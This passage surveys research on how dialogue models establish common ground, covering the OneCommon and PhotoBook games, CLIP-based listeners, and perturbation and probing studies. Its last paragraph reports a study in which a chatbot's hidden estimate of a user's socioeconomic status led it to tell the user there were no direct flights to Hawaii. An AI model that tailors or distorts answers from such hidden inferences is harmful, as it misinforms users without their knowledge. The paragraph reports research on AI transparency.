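Without the reference module, two copies of the baseline hardly did better than the silent players. The complete baseline beat the silent players by 5 or 6 percentage points. Its success rate alone is very weak evidence that its messages conveyed anything, though it doesn't show that the baseline was following the darkest-dot rule either. Fried and colleagues later reimplemented the baseline with some changes and reached 50.7% with four shared dots, still far below the human rate.

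### The right number of dots in the wrong places

On reference resolution, Udagawa and Aizawa report that the baseline judged 85.9% of individual dots correctly but found the exact set for only 33.7% of expressions. Most expressions refer to just one of the seven dots, so 85.9% is only about 7 points above what a system would score by answering "no" for every dot (about 79%). The 33.7% is roughly what one would expect if the system made its seven decisions independently, because 0.859 to the seventh power is about 0.35.

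The baseline did best on expressions that referred to nothing, with an exact match of 84%, because phrases such as "I don't have that" are easy to recognise without looking at the dots. Exact match fell to 37% for single dots, 21% for pairs and 14% for groups of three. Players often use these groups to establish where they are.

Udagawa, Yamazaki and Aizawa (2020), in *A Linguistic Analysis of Visually Grounded Dialogues Based on Spatial Expressions*, found that deciding on each dot separately often produced the wrong number of dots. They added a module that predicts how many dots an expression refers to, and it was right 92% of the time. If it predicted two, the system took the two highest-scoring dots. This raised exact match from 33% to 55% without changing how the network stored the conversation.

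Udagawa and colleagues then tested what the improved system had learned from the players' descriptions. In 600 dialogues, they marked expressions such as "to the left of" and "darker than" and identified the objects being compared. If a player said that one dot was to the left of another, a simple program checked whether the dots the system had picked were arranged that way. The researchers repeated the tests with systems that had no access to the relevant property.

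For directions such as left and above, the system passed 65.5% of the tests, compared with 95.5% for people's annotations. It still passed 64.1% without any information about where the dots were, so it was making almost no use of position. It did better with comparisons of shade, passing 75% with information about shade and 49% without it, so it had learned to use shade to some extent. The results for size were similar.

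Position has also been difficult for much larger models. In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss a room that each saw from a different place. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model overall, recognised objects visible from both places 92% of the time. When asked to choose from four answers for the direction of an object outside one copy's view, it was correct only 46% of the time. Across all five tasks it scored 72%, compared with 95% for pairs of people. The rooms and questions are quite different from OneCommon's, but models were again better at agreeing on an object than at working out where it was.

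### Choosing correctly without following the references

A system that chooses a dot by following the conversation should choose better in dialogues where it resolves the references better. Udagawa and Aizawa tested this with the complete baseline by correlating the average accuracy of its judgements about individual dots in each dialogue with whether it predicted the player's final choice. The correlation averaged only 0.23 over ten training runs, so differences in reference accuracy accounted for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in choosing correctly.

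A weak correlation could arise even if a system chooses the right dot because it understood its partner. The average covers every expression in a dialogue, including early descriptions that the partner couldn't match and that didn't affect the outcome. A system might misinterpret those but understand the final proposal. Accuracy on individual dots is also a coarse measure, because much of it comes from correctly judging that a dot isn't being described. There is no corresponding correlation for people to show how strong the relationship should be.

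Udagawa and Aizawa examined individual dialogues and found that the baseline often chose correctly without tracking which dots the players were referring to. People favour dark dots, and their last message often repeats the size and shade of the dot they have agreed on. A system could combine those two clues and do fairly well without knowing which earlier dots the players had discussed or rejected.

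The same gap appeared when the baseline produced its own messages. In one game between two copies, the first wrote that it had a large black dot with a smaller dark dot to its right. The second replied, "I see that . Let's pick the large black dot". When the second copy's reference module processed the phrase "the large black dot", it selected no dot, although the exchange looks like efficient grounding, with a presentation, a sign of understanding and a proposal. Udagawa and Aizawa often saw the model produce messages it could not interpret.

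The reference module is separate from the writing module and made many mistakes, so a particular dot may still have influenced the wording. But the system did not reliably connect agreeing to a description with finding what it described. It had learned to write by predicting human messages from successful games, where "I see that" is a common reply and usually true. Clark and Brennan treat such a reply as positive evidence of understanding, and under Traum's table it would count as an acknowledgement, so a program that tracked grounding from the words alone would have marked the description as grounded.

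A model can lose the game by agreeing with a person without having identified the dot they mean. Fried and colleagues, whose 2021 system added a memory for each dot, were the first to test the baseline with people. In one game, a person said "I don't see that" and described a different dot, a dark grey one between seven and eight o'clock in their view. The baseline answered "yes". The person proposed choosing that dot, the baseline wrote "ok", and the two selected different dots. Fried and colleagues also found that the baseline's descriptions often didn't match the dots in its own view, and that it won less often with people than with copies of itself.

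### Moving dots and the upkeep of common ground

A game of OneCommon ends as soon as the players agree on something, but in ordinary life people have to keep using what they agreed on as the situation changes. To test whether players can do this, Udagawa and Aizawa (2021) extended the game into Dynamic-OneCommon in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*.

In each turn, the players watch the dots drift along curved paths, then talk and select one. If their selections match, both windows shift to show different parts of the field, and another turn begins. The game ends after a mismatch or five successful turns. At each selection, both players see seven dots, with four to six in common. No dot can stay in common for more than three selections in a row, so players who reach the later turns can't keep choosing the same one. They can replay the animations whenever they like, so the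 game doesn't test how well they remember movements.

Success in the first turn measures how well the players create common ground, and the number of successful turns measures how well they maintain it. In later turns, the players can choose the same dot again if it is still in both windows. If it has left at least one window, they have to update their common ground, for instance by using a neighbour of the old dot to find a new one.

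Online workers produced 5,617 dialogues for the corpus. The dialogues averaged 3.31 successful turns, and more than half of the pairs completed all five. With four shared dots, pairs succeeded in 73% of first turns, compared with 66% in the original game, probably because movement gave them more to describe. When the dot chosen in the previous turn remained in both windows, they succeeded 95% of the time with messages half as long, such as "same again?".

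Even when the old dot had gone, their success rate with four shared dots was 82%, higher than in the first turn. One player wrote that they had lost the light dot but could still see the darker one that had been on its left. That player was using the old agreement as a landmark, which requires remembering more than the chosen dot. The comparison with the first turn somewhat favors the later turns, because pairs who failed at the start never reached them.

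The baseline for the new game follows the same plan as the earlier one, and Udagawa and Aizawa first trained it on the original OneCommon. One recurrent network reads the words from all the turns. For each dot, another recurrent network processes a series of still frames from the animation, so the dot's vector now reflects its movement, but still not what the players have said about it. The baseline also receives a marker showing which dot it selected in the previous turn. Because the game continues only after matching selections, this marker always records the dot on which the players last agreed.

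The effect of that marker is easiest to see in the turns where the old dot is still shared.

| Task and player | First turn | Later turn, old dot still shared | Later turn, old dot gone from a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a player's choice: baseline | 76.4% | 96.6% | 67.4% |
| Predicting a player's choice: baseline without the marker | 76.1% | 83.3% | 67.8% |
| Predicting a player's choice: people | 97.0% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
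| Playing with a person: baseline | 44.5% | 81.9% | 44.4% |
| Playing with a person: another person | 80.5% | 96.7% | 86.6% |

When the previous choice was marked, the baseline predicted repeated choices almost as well as people, who had to work out that choice for themselves. Removing the marker lowered the baseline's accuracy by 13 percentage points. The recurrent state kept some information about which dot the players had agreed on, but it was a poor substitute for an explicit record, even for a single fact from the previous turn.

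The marker didn't help the baseline predict what players would choose once the old dot was out of view. In those turns, people were right 95.8% of the time and the baseline only about two thirds of the time. In self-play, the baseline did use the marker to coordinate on a new dot. Removing the marker reduced success with four shared dots from 49% to 29%. But 49% was barely higher than the 47% success rate in the first turn, when there was no previous agreement to build on. Two copies of the baseline averaged 1.94 successful turns, and almost never failed when they could choose the old dot again.

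With human partners, the average fell to 1.00. The baseline succeeded in 44.5% of first turns, while the silent darkest-dot rule would succeed in about 57% if games with four, five and six shared dots were equally common. This comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage because its human partner wasn't following any such rule. But two people playing together succeeded in 80.5% of first turns, so the game itself doesn't explain the baseline's low success rate.

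Udagawa and Aizawa also found that self-play could be misleading about what the system needed. In a sample of the corpus, a third of people's messages described how dots had moved. When the researchers gave the baseline only the last frame of each turn, so that it could not see movement, its self-play average rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.02. When it played with people, the same change reduced its average from 1.00 to 0.79. Two copies of the baseline could coordinate without seeing the dots move, but a person might describe a dot by its path and expect the partner to have seen it.

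## PhotoBook and the memory of earlier descriptions, 2019 to 2023

Players of Dynamic-OneCommon could often agree to keep the same dot by writing "same again?", because they had chosen it only a moment before. In PhotoBook, a photograph that two players have discussed may disappear for a round or two and then return alongside different photographs. To refer to it again quickly, the players have to remember what they called it.

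Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2019), in *The PhotoBook Dataset*, describe a two-player game of five rounds. In each round, each player sees their own page of six similar photographs, some of which appear on both pages. Each player has to mark three highlighted photographs as common or different, which they work out by typing messages to each other. Neither player has a fixed role. The players then see which labels were right and move on to new pages. A game uses twelve photographs in all, and each appears five times across the two players' pages.

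All twelve photographs in a game show the same two main kinds of object, such as a person and a cat, so "the one with the cat" would not single out a photograph. Online workers completed 2,506 games for the dataset. On average, a game took 14 minutes, and the two players got 28.6 of their 30 labels right. The first round took almost three minutes and the fifth about half as long.

### Shorter descriptions and conceptual pacts

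In one game, a player asked about "a boy with a teal coloured shirt with yellow holding a bear" that wore a red shirt. The next time the photo came up, the partner wrote "Boy with teal shirt and bear with red shirt?" After that, the first player asked only "Teal shirt boy?"

Haber and colleagues hand-annotated the first and last descriptions of six photographs in ten games. The average length fell from 10.0 tokens to 5.7, but the number of content words, such as nouns and adjectives, hardly changed (5.2 and 5.1). On average, then, the players mainly dropped words like "a" and "with", although "Teal shirt boy" also leaves out the bear. The reduction was smaller than the fivefold one in the tangram experiment, perhaps because the photographs show things that already have names, such as a boy and a bear.

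In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a pair's temporary agreement to think of an object in a certain way. The pair's short name for the object depends on this agreement. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) distinguishes a pact, which one pair makes and may renegotiate, from a convention, which a whole community shares. *Refer, Reuse, Reduce* (Takmaz, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from two PhotoBook games that included the same photograph of a white dog. One pair came to call it "the wine glass dog" and the other "the dog on the red chair", and either name might have confused the pair that had not settled on it.

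Barr and Keysar's experiment with a new speaker casts doubt on the idea that a pact is specific to the pair who formed it. PhotoBook could help test this idea because Haber and colleagues paired workers so that someone could see the same photographs again with a new partner. They left that analysis for later work.

### The History model

To find out whether earlier descriptions help a network resolve later ones, Haber and colleagues first wrote a program to sort the messages by photograph, using the players' labelling actions. If one player wrote "I do not have that one" and the other then marked a photograph as different, the program assigned the messages leading up to that action to that photograph. Each group of messages is a segment, and all the segments about one photograph form its reference chain.

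The network's task was to read one segment and decide which of the photographs it was about. The version called History works in four steps:

1. An LSTM reads the segment, and its last state becomes the segment's vector.
2. An image-recognition network supplies 2,048 numbers for each photograph, and a trained layer reduces them to 512, the size of the LSTM's state.
3. A second LSTM reads the earlier segments in that photograph's chain. The model adds its last state to the photograph's vector.
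4. The model sets negative numbers in the sum to zero, rescales it to a length of 1 and multiplies it by the segment's vector. It then applies a sigmoid and selects every photograph that scores above 0.5.

The No-History version skips the third step. To see what the addition can do, suppose each vector had just two numbers, one for "bicycle" and one for "strange". Real vectors have no such labels. A photograph of a bicycle might have the vector (1, 0), and the one-word segment "strange" the vector (0, 1). Their dot product gives a score of 0. If the players had called the photograph strange before, the second LSTM might contribute (0, 1). Adding this to the photograph's vector gives (1, 1), which is rescaled to about (0.71, 0.71), and the score rises to 0.71.

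Like DynoNet, the History model has a separate memory for each object. But DynoNet matched words to entities as messages arrived, while the History model relies on a program that sorted the conversation in advance using the players' clicks. The experiment therefore tests whether a memory already organised for the model is useful. When annotators checked 20 dialogues, they found that 28% of the segments also referred to photographs the program had not assigned to them.

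| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 65.43 | 77.41 | 56.66 |
| No-History | 64.86 | 75.86 | 56.65 |
| History without images | 45.59 | 63.18 | 35.66 |
| Random choice | 23.47 | 49.95 | 15.34 |

Precision is the percentage of selected photographs that were correct, recall is the percentage of correct photographs that the model selected, and F1 combines the two. The history-without-images model could only compare the current words with the earlier ones. It did much better than chance, so players repeat themselves enough for wording alone to help identify the photographs, but it scored about 20 points lower than the models that were given images.

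### A small average gain

Adding the history raised F1 by only 0.57 points. The model found about 140 more of the 9,025 correct photographs in the test set, but also produced roughly 100 more false positives.

An average over all mentions understates the value of history, because a first mention has no earlier description to draw on. The lengths of the reference chains imply that 31% of the correct photographs in the test set were first mentions, but this explains little of why the gain was so small. Even if the whole improvement in recall came from later mentions, recall on those mentions would have risen by only about 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 overall.

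A bigger reason is that most short names still describe something visible. One pair began with a woman at a monitor "holding a plastic carrot" and ended with "the carrot lady". No other photograph on the page had a carrot in it, so both versions of the model found the right one. Another pair began with "a strange bike with two visible wheels in the back", then wrote "strange one", "strange bike again yes" and finally just "strange". Only the History model found the right photograph from that last message. The earlier segments connected the word to the photograph and mentioned the bike and its wheels, which the last message left out. If a test contains many names like "the carrot lady" and few like "strange", a memory can be indispensable in some cases and barely change the average.

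The History model had better recall than No-History once a photograph had been mentioned before, but its performance still declined along the chain of mentions. Precision was close to 60% for first mentions and about 20 points lower for the last ones. People became faster and made fewer labelling mistakes over the same rounds, so they evidently got more out of the earlier conversation than this model could.

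### Writing the next description

Listening is only half of a conceptual pact. Takmaz and colleagues trained networks to write the next description of a photograph, using 16,525 chains with at most one message per round. They compared three versions:

- Ref sees the six photographs on the page and knows which one to describe, but has no access to the conversation.
- ReRef also reads the previous description of that photograph. As it writes each word, it applies attention to the words of that description.
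- Copy adds a mechanism borrowed from text summarisation. At each step, it combines the probability of copying a word from the previous description with the probability of choosing one from its general vocabulary.

ReRef and Copy use only the latest description. Giving the model the whole chain of descriptions did not improve results, perhaps because the latest one already contained what the pair had decided to keep.

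Takmaz and colleagues compared the generated descriptions with human-written ones, using measures such as BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs. They also built a listener, an improved variant of the History model, and tested whether it could pick out the right photograph from a generated description. The last row of the table gives the listener's results for human-written descriptions.

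| Speaker | BLEU-2, first mention | BLEU-2, later mentions | Listener correct, first mention | Listener correct, later mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref | 20.8 | 23.1 | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| ReRef | 33.1 | 52.2 | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| ReRef, repeating its first description | – | 36.7 | – | 90.1% |
| Copy | 25.3 | 43.1 | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| People | – | – | 80.3% | 88.7% |

With the listener, ReRef beat Ref by 33 points on first mentions, when there was no earlier description to remember, and by 31 points on later mentions. The lead on later mentions is therefore weak evidence for memory. Takmaz and colleagues attribute the first-mention lead to ReRef's greater complexity. A fairer comparison is with the same model repeating its first description word for word, which ReRef beats by about two points.

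The listener is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It identified the right photograph more often from ReRef's descriptions than from those written by people. Errors in the chains may explain part of this difference, since about 14% of the extracted messages in a hand-checked sample did not match the photograph the program had assigned. ReRef's smaller vocabulary may also have made its descriptions easier to match, as it used only 760 different words on the test set, compared with 2,332 for people.

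There is much better evidence that memory changed how the model wrote. ReRef's overlap with human wording rose by 19 points from first to later mentions, while Ref's rose by two. People's messages shortened from 11.3 tokens to 8.3 and ReRef's from 11.3 to 7.2, while Ref's stayed at almost 14. People took about 60% of the content words in a later description from the previous one, and ReRef and Copy reused even more.

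ReRef could also shorten a description as people do. After a person wrote "lady with basket?", it produced "basket lady?" In another game, after a message asking about "headband guy", ReRef wrote "tattoo guy?" That name fitted the photograph, but nobody had used the word "tattoo" for it before, and a partner who knew him as headband guy might have wondered whether the message was about somebody else. Copy used the same content word twice in 18% of its messages, as in "runway runway woman".

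Memory helped the listener too. When Takmaz and colleagues removed the previous descriptions, the listener's accuracy on people's later mentions dropped from 88.7% to 84.8%. This effect is clearer than any in the History experiment, although the data may exaggerate it. The program that built the chains used each description it selected to find the next one, so it favoured later messages that resembled earlier ones.

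ReRef's memory holds words for a referent without any record of whether the partner accepted them. The program built chains from photographs that a player had marked as common, so most of the descriptions had probably worked. A model trained on them therefore has few examples of a speaker abandoning a name that the partner didn't understand. Willemsen and Skantze (2024), in *Referring Expression Generation in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Discourse-aware Comprehension Guiding*, later had a model write several candidate descriptions and ranked them by how well each would identify the image given the conversation so far. In a test, people found the right image more often with the top-ranked candidates than with the model's default output. The ranking predicts whether a listener will understand, but it does so before the partner has replied.

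### Matching words to pictures with CLIP

By 2022, researchers could match a description to a photograph without training a model on PhotoBook. They could use CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. A higher score means a better match.

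Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2022), in *Less Descriptive yet Discriminative*, tested CLIP on 1,078 messages that people had matched to photographs by hand. For each message, CLIP had to choose among the six photographs on the speaker's page without the rest of the conversation, and it chose correctly 80% of the time. The messages shrank from 13.3 tokens at the first mention to 7.8 at the fourth and became worse captions, but CLIP's accuracy did not fall significantly. Players apparently kept the words that distinguished the photograph from the others on the page.

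Putting the previous description in front of the current one made CLIP more certain but not more accurate. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options, fell from 0.79 to 0.62 at the fourth mention. This suggests that the earlier words contained relevant information but rarely changed the final choice. CLIP was not trained to combine successive messages from a conversation, so a system built for that might have used the earlier words better.

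### CLIPScore as an implicit reference chain

The systems described so far resolve or write one description at a time. None decides whether the partner has a given photograph, as players must. Wu, Chou and Li (2023), in *Listener Model for the PhotoBook Referential Game*, built a listener that makes this decision but cannot write messages. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) later used PhotoBook to study how vision-language models converse.

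The listener is based on DeBERTa, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. It reads all the messages of one round, with markers showing who wrote each. For every message, CLIP computes six scores, one for each photograph on the page. A trained layer turns these scores into a vector, which the model adds to the vectors of all the message's tokens in every DeBERTa layer. If a player asks about a red motorcycle parked in front of a black car, the score for the matching photograph should rise sharply. DeBERTa can then connect this rise to a reply such as "I have that one".

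Wu and colleagues call these jumps an "implicit reference chain" because they indicate which photograph each message is about without a separate program to sort the conversation. After every token, the model combines DeBERTa's current vector with features of a highlighted photograph and gives probabilities for the labels "common", "different" and "undecided". These probabilities amount to a running estimate of whether the partner has that photograph.

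The listener correctly labelled 77.3% of photographs from themes that were not in its training data. Random guessing between common and different would give 50%, and human players reached 94.5%. Without the CLIPScores, accuracy fell to 64.8%, so the listener relied heavily on information about which photograph a message described.

Wu and colleagues also adapted the 2020 listener to this task and gave it explicit reference chains. It reached only 59.0%, but it reduced the whole round to a single vector and learned from one answer per photograph, while the new listener learned from a label at every token. When Wu and colleagues removed the per-token labels, the new listener's accuracy fell to 55.9%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an implicit chain works better than an explicit one.

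PhotoBook has a small collection of photographs, and each theme uses only five combinations of pages, so a network can memorise which photographs the players share and ignore what they write. In an additional experiment with one training run, the listener scored 97.4% on combinations it had seen in training, even with new players, but 63.7% on new combinations of familiar photographs. The 77.3% score does not have this problem because neither the photographs nor their themes appeared in training.

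### Whether matching can replace a memory

CLIPScore can substitute for one part of a memory, the record of what each expression meant, because the listener can use it to identify the photograph someone is describing. The listener cannot use it to interpret "yes" or "nope", because these words don't describe any photograph. In one round where the listener got all three labels wrong, the players had asked several questions at once and answered some of them up to four messages later. Wu and colleagues could not establish the cause of the mistakes, but a system has to remember which question is still open before it can use such an answer.

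The listener starts each round afresh, but the 77.3% also doesn't show that a player could do without a memory of earlier rounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the listener should ideally read all five rounds, since players carry their agreements forward, but a whole game runs to more than 1,000 tokens, longer than most of the available transformers had been trained to handle. They left this to future work, so their results don't measure what a memory across rounds would have added.

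A different game shows the limits of matching text with images more directly. In *Resolving References in Visually-Grounded Dialogue via Text Generation*, Willemsen, Qian and Skantze (2023) used 15 conversations in which pairs of players had to agree on a ranking of nine similar images. The conversations were freer than in PhotoBook and contained phrases such as "it" and "the one you mentioned". When BLIP-2, another model that matches text with images, saw only the phrase, it found the right image for 59% of the phrases, compared with 22% by chance.

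Willemsen and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to read the preceding conversation and rewrite each phrase as a full description. In their example, "that red one" becomes "the shiny red apple", combining details from three messages. When GPT-3 could read seven messages, its descriptions raised BLIP-2's accuracy to 71%. Descriptions that people had prepared from the same seven messages gave 74%. With the same matching model, descriptions based on everything the players had said about an image gave about 83%, 24 points more than the bare phrase. People who read the conversation alongside the images scored about 91%.

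The 59% is not directly comparable with CLIP's 80% on PhotoBook, where the model received a whole message that someone had chosen because it described the photograph. But the difference fits the contrast between the carrot lady and the strange bike, since matching works well as long as the words still describe the picture. Tangram figures are a harder test because they have no ordinary names. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), models given no earlier conversation were only slightly better than chance at finding the figure a speaker meant. Their accuracy was about 80% with the history of the same game but only 30% to 50% with the history of other games, because the names one pair settles on don't necessarily carry over to another.

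## Tests of what a network's summary of the conversation contains, 2019 to 2022

The weak correlation (0.23) in OneCommon between resolving references and choosing correctly suggested that a system can score well in a collaborative game while making little use of the conversation. From 2019, researchers looked for more direct evidence of what dialogue models remember. Some altered the earlier conversation and checked whether the model's predictions changed, a method called perturbation. Others trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read facts from the model's internal state.

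### What each test can show

Suppose a model has read the exchange between Ann and Ben and is about to predict Ben's final "okay". A researcher deletes Ben's earlier remark that he sees nothing on the right, and the probability of "okay" stays the same. The model may have ignored the remark, or the remark may have been unnecessary because "okay" is a likely reply to almost any proposal. If the probability changes, the model may have been using the remark, or it may just be predicting poorly because it was never trained on conversations with missing remarks.

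A probe takes the vector *h* that the model has computed at some point in the conversation. The simplest kind calculates *Wh* + *b* and turns the result into probabilities. The researcher trains *W* and *b* on examples with known answers, without changing the model. If the probe then correctly predicts, in new conversations, whether Ben has mentioned the lower-left dot, the model's state contains that information.

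A model may never use information that a probe can decode from its state. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) compares this to decoding objects from the retina, which can work even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. A powerful probe can also memorise answers, so researchers often run a control, such as giving the same probe random numbers in place of the model's state.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deliberately using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help with the task. A probe of these networks could still tell past from present in other sentences 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was at most two points higher for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors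 the networks started with.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its state, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this by erasing grammatical properties from a language model's state, and found that a high probe score for a property did not mean the model relied on it.

### Shuffled and deleted messages

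Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known perturbation test in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, and a small two-layer transformer to predict the next message in a conversation, using four collections of dialogues, including MutualFriends. They altered the conversation history in ten ways. Some of these changes removed or rearranged whole messages, and others removed or rearranged the words in every message.

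They measured the effect as a rise in perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The table gives some of their results for the two networks with attention.

| Dialogues and network | Perplexity, history intact | Rise with only the last message | Rise with messages shuffled | Rise with words shuffled |
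|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations: LSTM with attention | 29.65 | 4.76 | 2.54 | 2.82 |
| Everyday conversations: transformer | 28.73 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| MutualFriends: LSTM with attention | 10.60 | 32.13 | 1.24 | 2.35 |
| MutualFriends: transformer | 10.63 | 20.11 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| Artificial restaurant bookings: LSTM with attention | 1.06 | 9.14 | 41.21 | 0.25 |
| Artificial restaurant bookings: transformer | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

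Most of the changes were small. Shuffling the words in every message made almost no difference to the transformer, which suggests that it treated each message as a bag of words. In one shopping conversation, the LSTM with attention replied "How much is it?" whether or not the words in the earlier messages were shuffled. Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models used far less of the conversation history than they were given.

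MutualFriends is an exception. The perplexity of the networks with attention tripled or quadrupled when they received only the last message, so they had been using earlier messages. The order of those messages mattered much less, probably because a school or company is informative wherever in the conversation someone mentioned it. The plain LSTM, which could access earlier messages only through its recurrent state, had a perplexity of 14.17 with the full history, the worst of the three networks. Removing the earlier messages raised it by just 1.44. The LSTM's single vector apparently held little of the information that the other networks used in the same conversations.

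Greater sensitivity can be misleading, although Sankar and colleagues treat it as the better result. On the restaurant bookings, for example, the transformer's perplexity was still only 1.45 after the messages were shuffled, so it typically gave the right word a probability of about 69%. Most of the words were therefore predictable without the original order. The LSTM with attention typically gave the right word a probability of about 2% on the same shuffled messages. It had probably come to depend on the fixed sequence of a scripted dialogue, which is a weakness more than a sign of good memory.

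### Questions that don't need the conversation

A model may not learn to use the conversation history if its training data rarely requires it. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, examined whether this was true of VisDial, a large dataset introduced in *Visual Dialog* (2016). In each conversation, one person asks ten questions about a photograph that only the other person can see. Both have read its caption. A model takes the place of the person answering and ranks 100 candidate answers to each question.

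Agarwal and colleagues tested how often VisDial questions depend on the earlier conversation. They showed online workers a photograph and one question, without the conversation, and asked whether they could answer it. Three workers judged each question, and at least two agreed on 885 questions. For 594 of these (67%), the workers said they could confidently answer from the image alone. They said they needed the earlier conversation for only 97 (11%). The rest mostly required common sense or a guess. Although 38% of VisDial's questions contain a pronoun, many of these pronouns don't refer to anything mentioned earlier, such as the "it" in "Is it sunny?"

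These are the workers' own estimates of what they could answer, and nobody checked them. They still help explain why a network that never saw the conversation did so well. Agarwal and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how close to the top it placed all the acceptable answers. After fine-tuning, the network without history scored 70.8, and the best of four versions with history scored 72.2.

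They then repeated the comparison on the 97 questions that needed history. A version that used the conversation to interpret the question before processing the image beat the network without history by 0.5 points on the full set and 4.3 points on the 97 questions. Another version, which processed the conversation and the image separately and joined the results at the end, led by 1.4 points on the full set and 1.2 on the 97. With so few questions, the difference between the two versions may be partly luck, but it suggests that both explanations for weak use of history are true, namely that VisDial seldom requires the conversation and that some networks are poorly built to use it when it does.

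Conversation history can also help for reasons that have little to do with common ground. In an experiment in *Visual Dialog*, people who read the conversation without seeing the photograph put the right answer among their top five 70.5% of the time. The best model, which also had the photograph, did so 69.4% of the time. The earlier answers describe the scene, so they partly make up for not seeing it. They also show whether the person answering tends to write "no" or "not that I can see", which helps in picking that person's exact words from a list.

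### Private and shared facts

In *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, Madureira and Schlangen (2022) used probes to test whether models trained on VisDial keep something like Lewis's conversational scoreboard. Their opening example is a speaker who loses track of what they have already said, telling a friend on the phone "There's a cute dog outside!" and then replying "What dog?" when the friend asks what colour it is.

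VisDial suits this purpose because the two people start with different knowledge. For example, only the answerer can see that it is sunny in the photograph. Madureira and Schlangen call that fact private until the answerer discloses it and shared from then on. They assume that the answerer is truthful, that the questioner never asks for something already known, and that a disclosed fact becomes shared at once. They acknowledge that real conversations don't always work like this, for instance when there is a misunderstanding.

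A program with 34 rules turned questions and answers into propositions for the test. It first tried to replace pronouns with the things they referred to. If someone asked "what color is the dog?" and the reply was "black", a rule produced the statement that the dog is black and its negation. The first is true to the answerer and the second is false, and both are private before that turn and shared afterwards. The program also used nouns and adjectives from the captions to make statements such as "there is a zebra", which are shared from the start.

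One can guess whether some statements are true from their wording alone. People seldom ask about a zebra unless the photograph contains one, so "there is a zebra" is usually true. Madureira and Schlangen therefore balanced the training data so that each statement appeared equally often as true and as false.

They tested three pairs of trained models, each with a questioner and an answerer. After each turn, they gave a probe the 512 numbers in which a model summarised the dialogue so far, along with a vector for one proposition. The answerer's probe classified the proposition as true or false to the answerer and as private or shared. The questioner's probe couldn't be expected to determine whether private propositions were true. The models' figures in the table are for turn 5, where private and shared propositions are fairly balanced. People judged a separate sample of 94 cases from various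 turns.

| Decision | Answerer's state | Questioner's state | Controls with a random or empty state | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private or shared | 77% | 78–79% | 60–69% | 98% |
| True or false | 72–73% | – | 51–53% | 94% |
| Both at once | 61–62% | – | 35–38% | 92% |

The probes beat every control, so the models' states did contain information about which facts were shared. But the controls show how much of the 77% to 79% a probe could achieve without the dialogue. Some topics tend to come up early and others late, so the proposition alone is a clue to whether anyone has mentioned it by turn 5.

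Madureira and Schlangen also followed each proposition through an entire dialogue and found the scoreboard unstable. The answerer's probe moved a proposition from private to shared at the correct turn 60% of the time, but did so at that turn and no other only 38% of the time. Some facts became shared, then private again, then shared. For more than half of the propositions, the probe's output switched between true and false during the dialogue. Some of this instability may come from the probe itself, but a system that relied on such a record could easily ask about something already established in the conversation.

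Even a perfect score would have been modest evidence of common ground. The experiment counts a fact as shared as soon as the answerer states it, so a probe can separate private from shared facts by detecting whether the topic has come up. The experiment therefore tests Ann's first record, what was said, and has no label for a fact that the questioner misunderstood or never accepted. Madureira and Schlangen also did not alter the models' states, so their experiment can't show whether the models used the information when choosing what to say. They suggest that VisDial may partly explain the weak results, since its players have little need to check that they understand each other.

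### Later tests on larger models

The networks in these three studies were tiny by the standards of 2026, but long conversations still contain much that the next reply doesn't need. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four language models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations between people and chatbots. Deleting the whole history made the answers clearly worse, but keeping only the latest exchange was often as good as keeping everything. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense by themselves. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), shuffling the turns in training dialogues mainly harmed consistency in the fifth of dialogues that depended most on earlier turns. As in PhotoBook, an average over all messages will therefore understate how much a model uses history when it needs it.

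Current models can also use their history too much. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 237 conversations in which models had done worse than when given the full instructions at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Because rerunning a conversation can change its outcome anyway, they also compared edited with unedited reruns for one model, and the edits still helped. The models were evidently building on some of their own earlier mistakes.

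Probing has produced better evidence that a model uses information in its internal state where researchers have also altered that state. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, then shifted the state towards particular values. For each attribute, GPT-4 could identify the direction of the shift from the chatbot's answers to at least 93% of test questions. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. The chatbot's estimates affected what it told the user, although the user had never agreed to those estimates and might not have known they existed.

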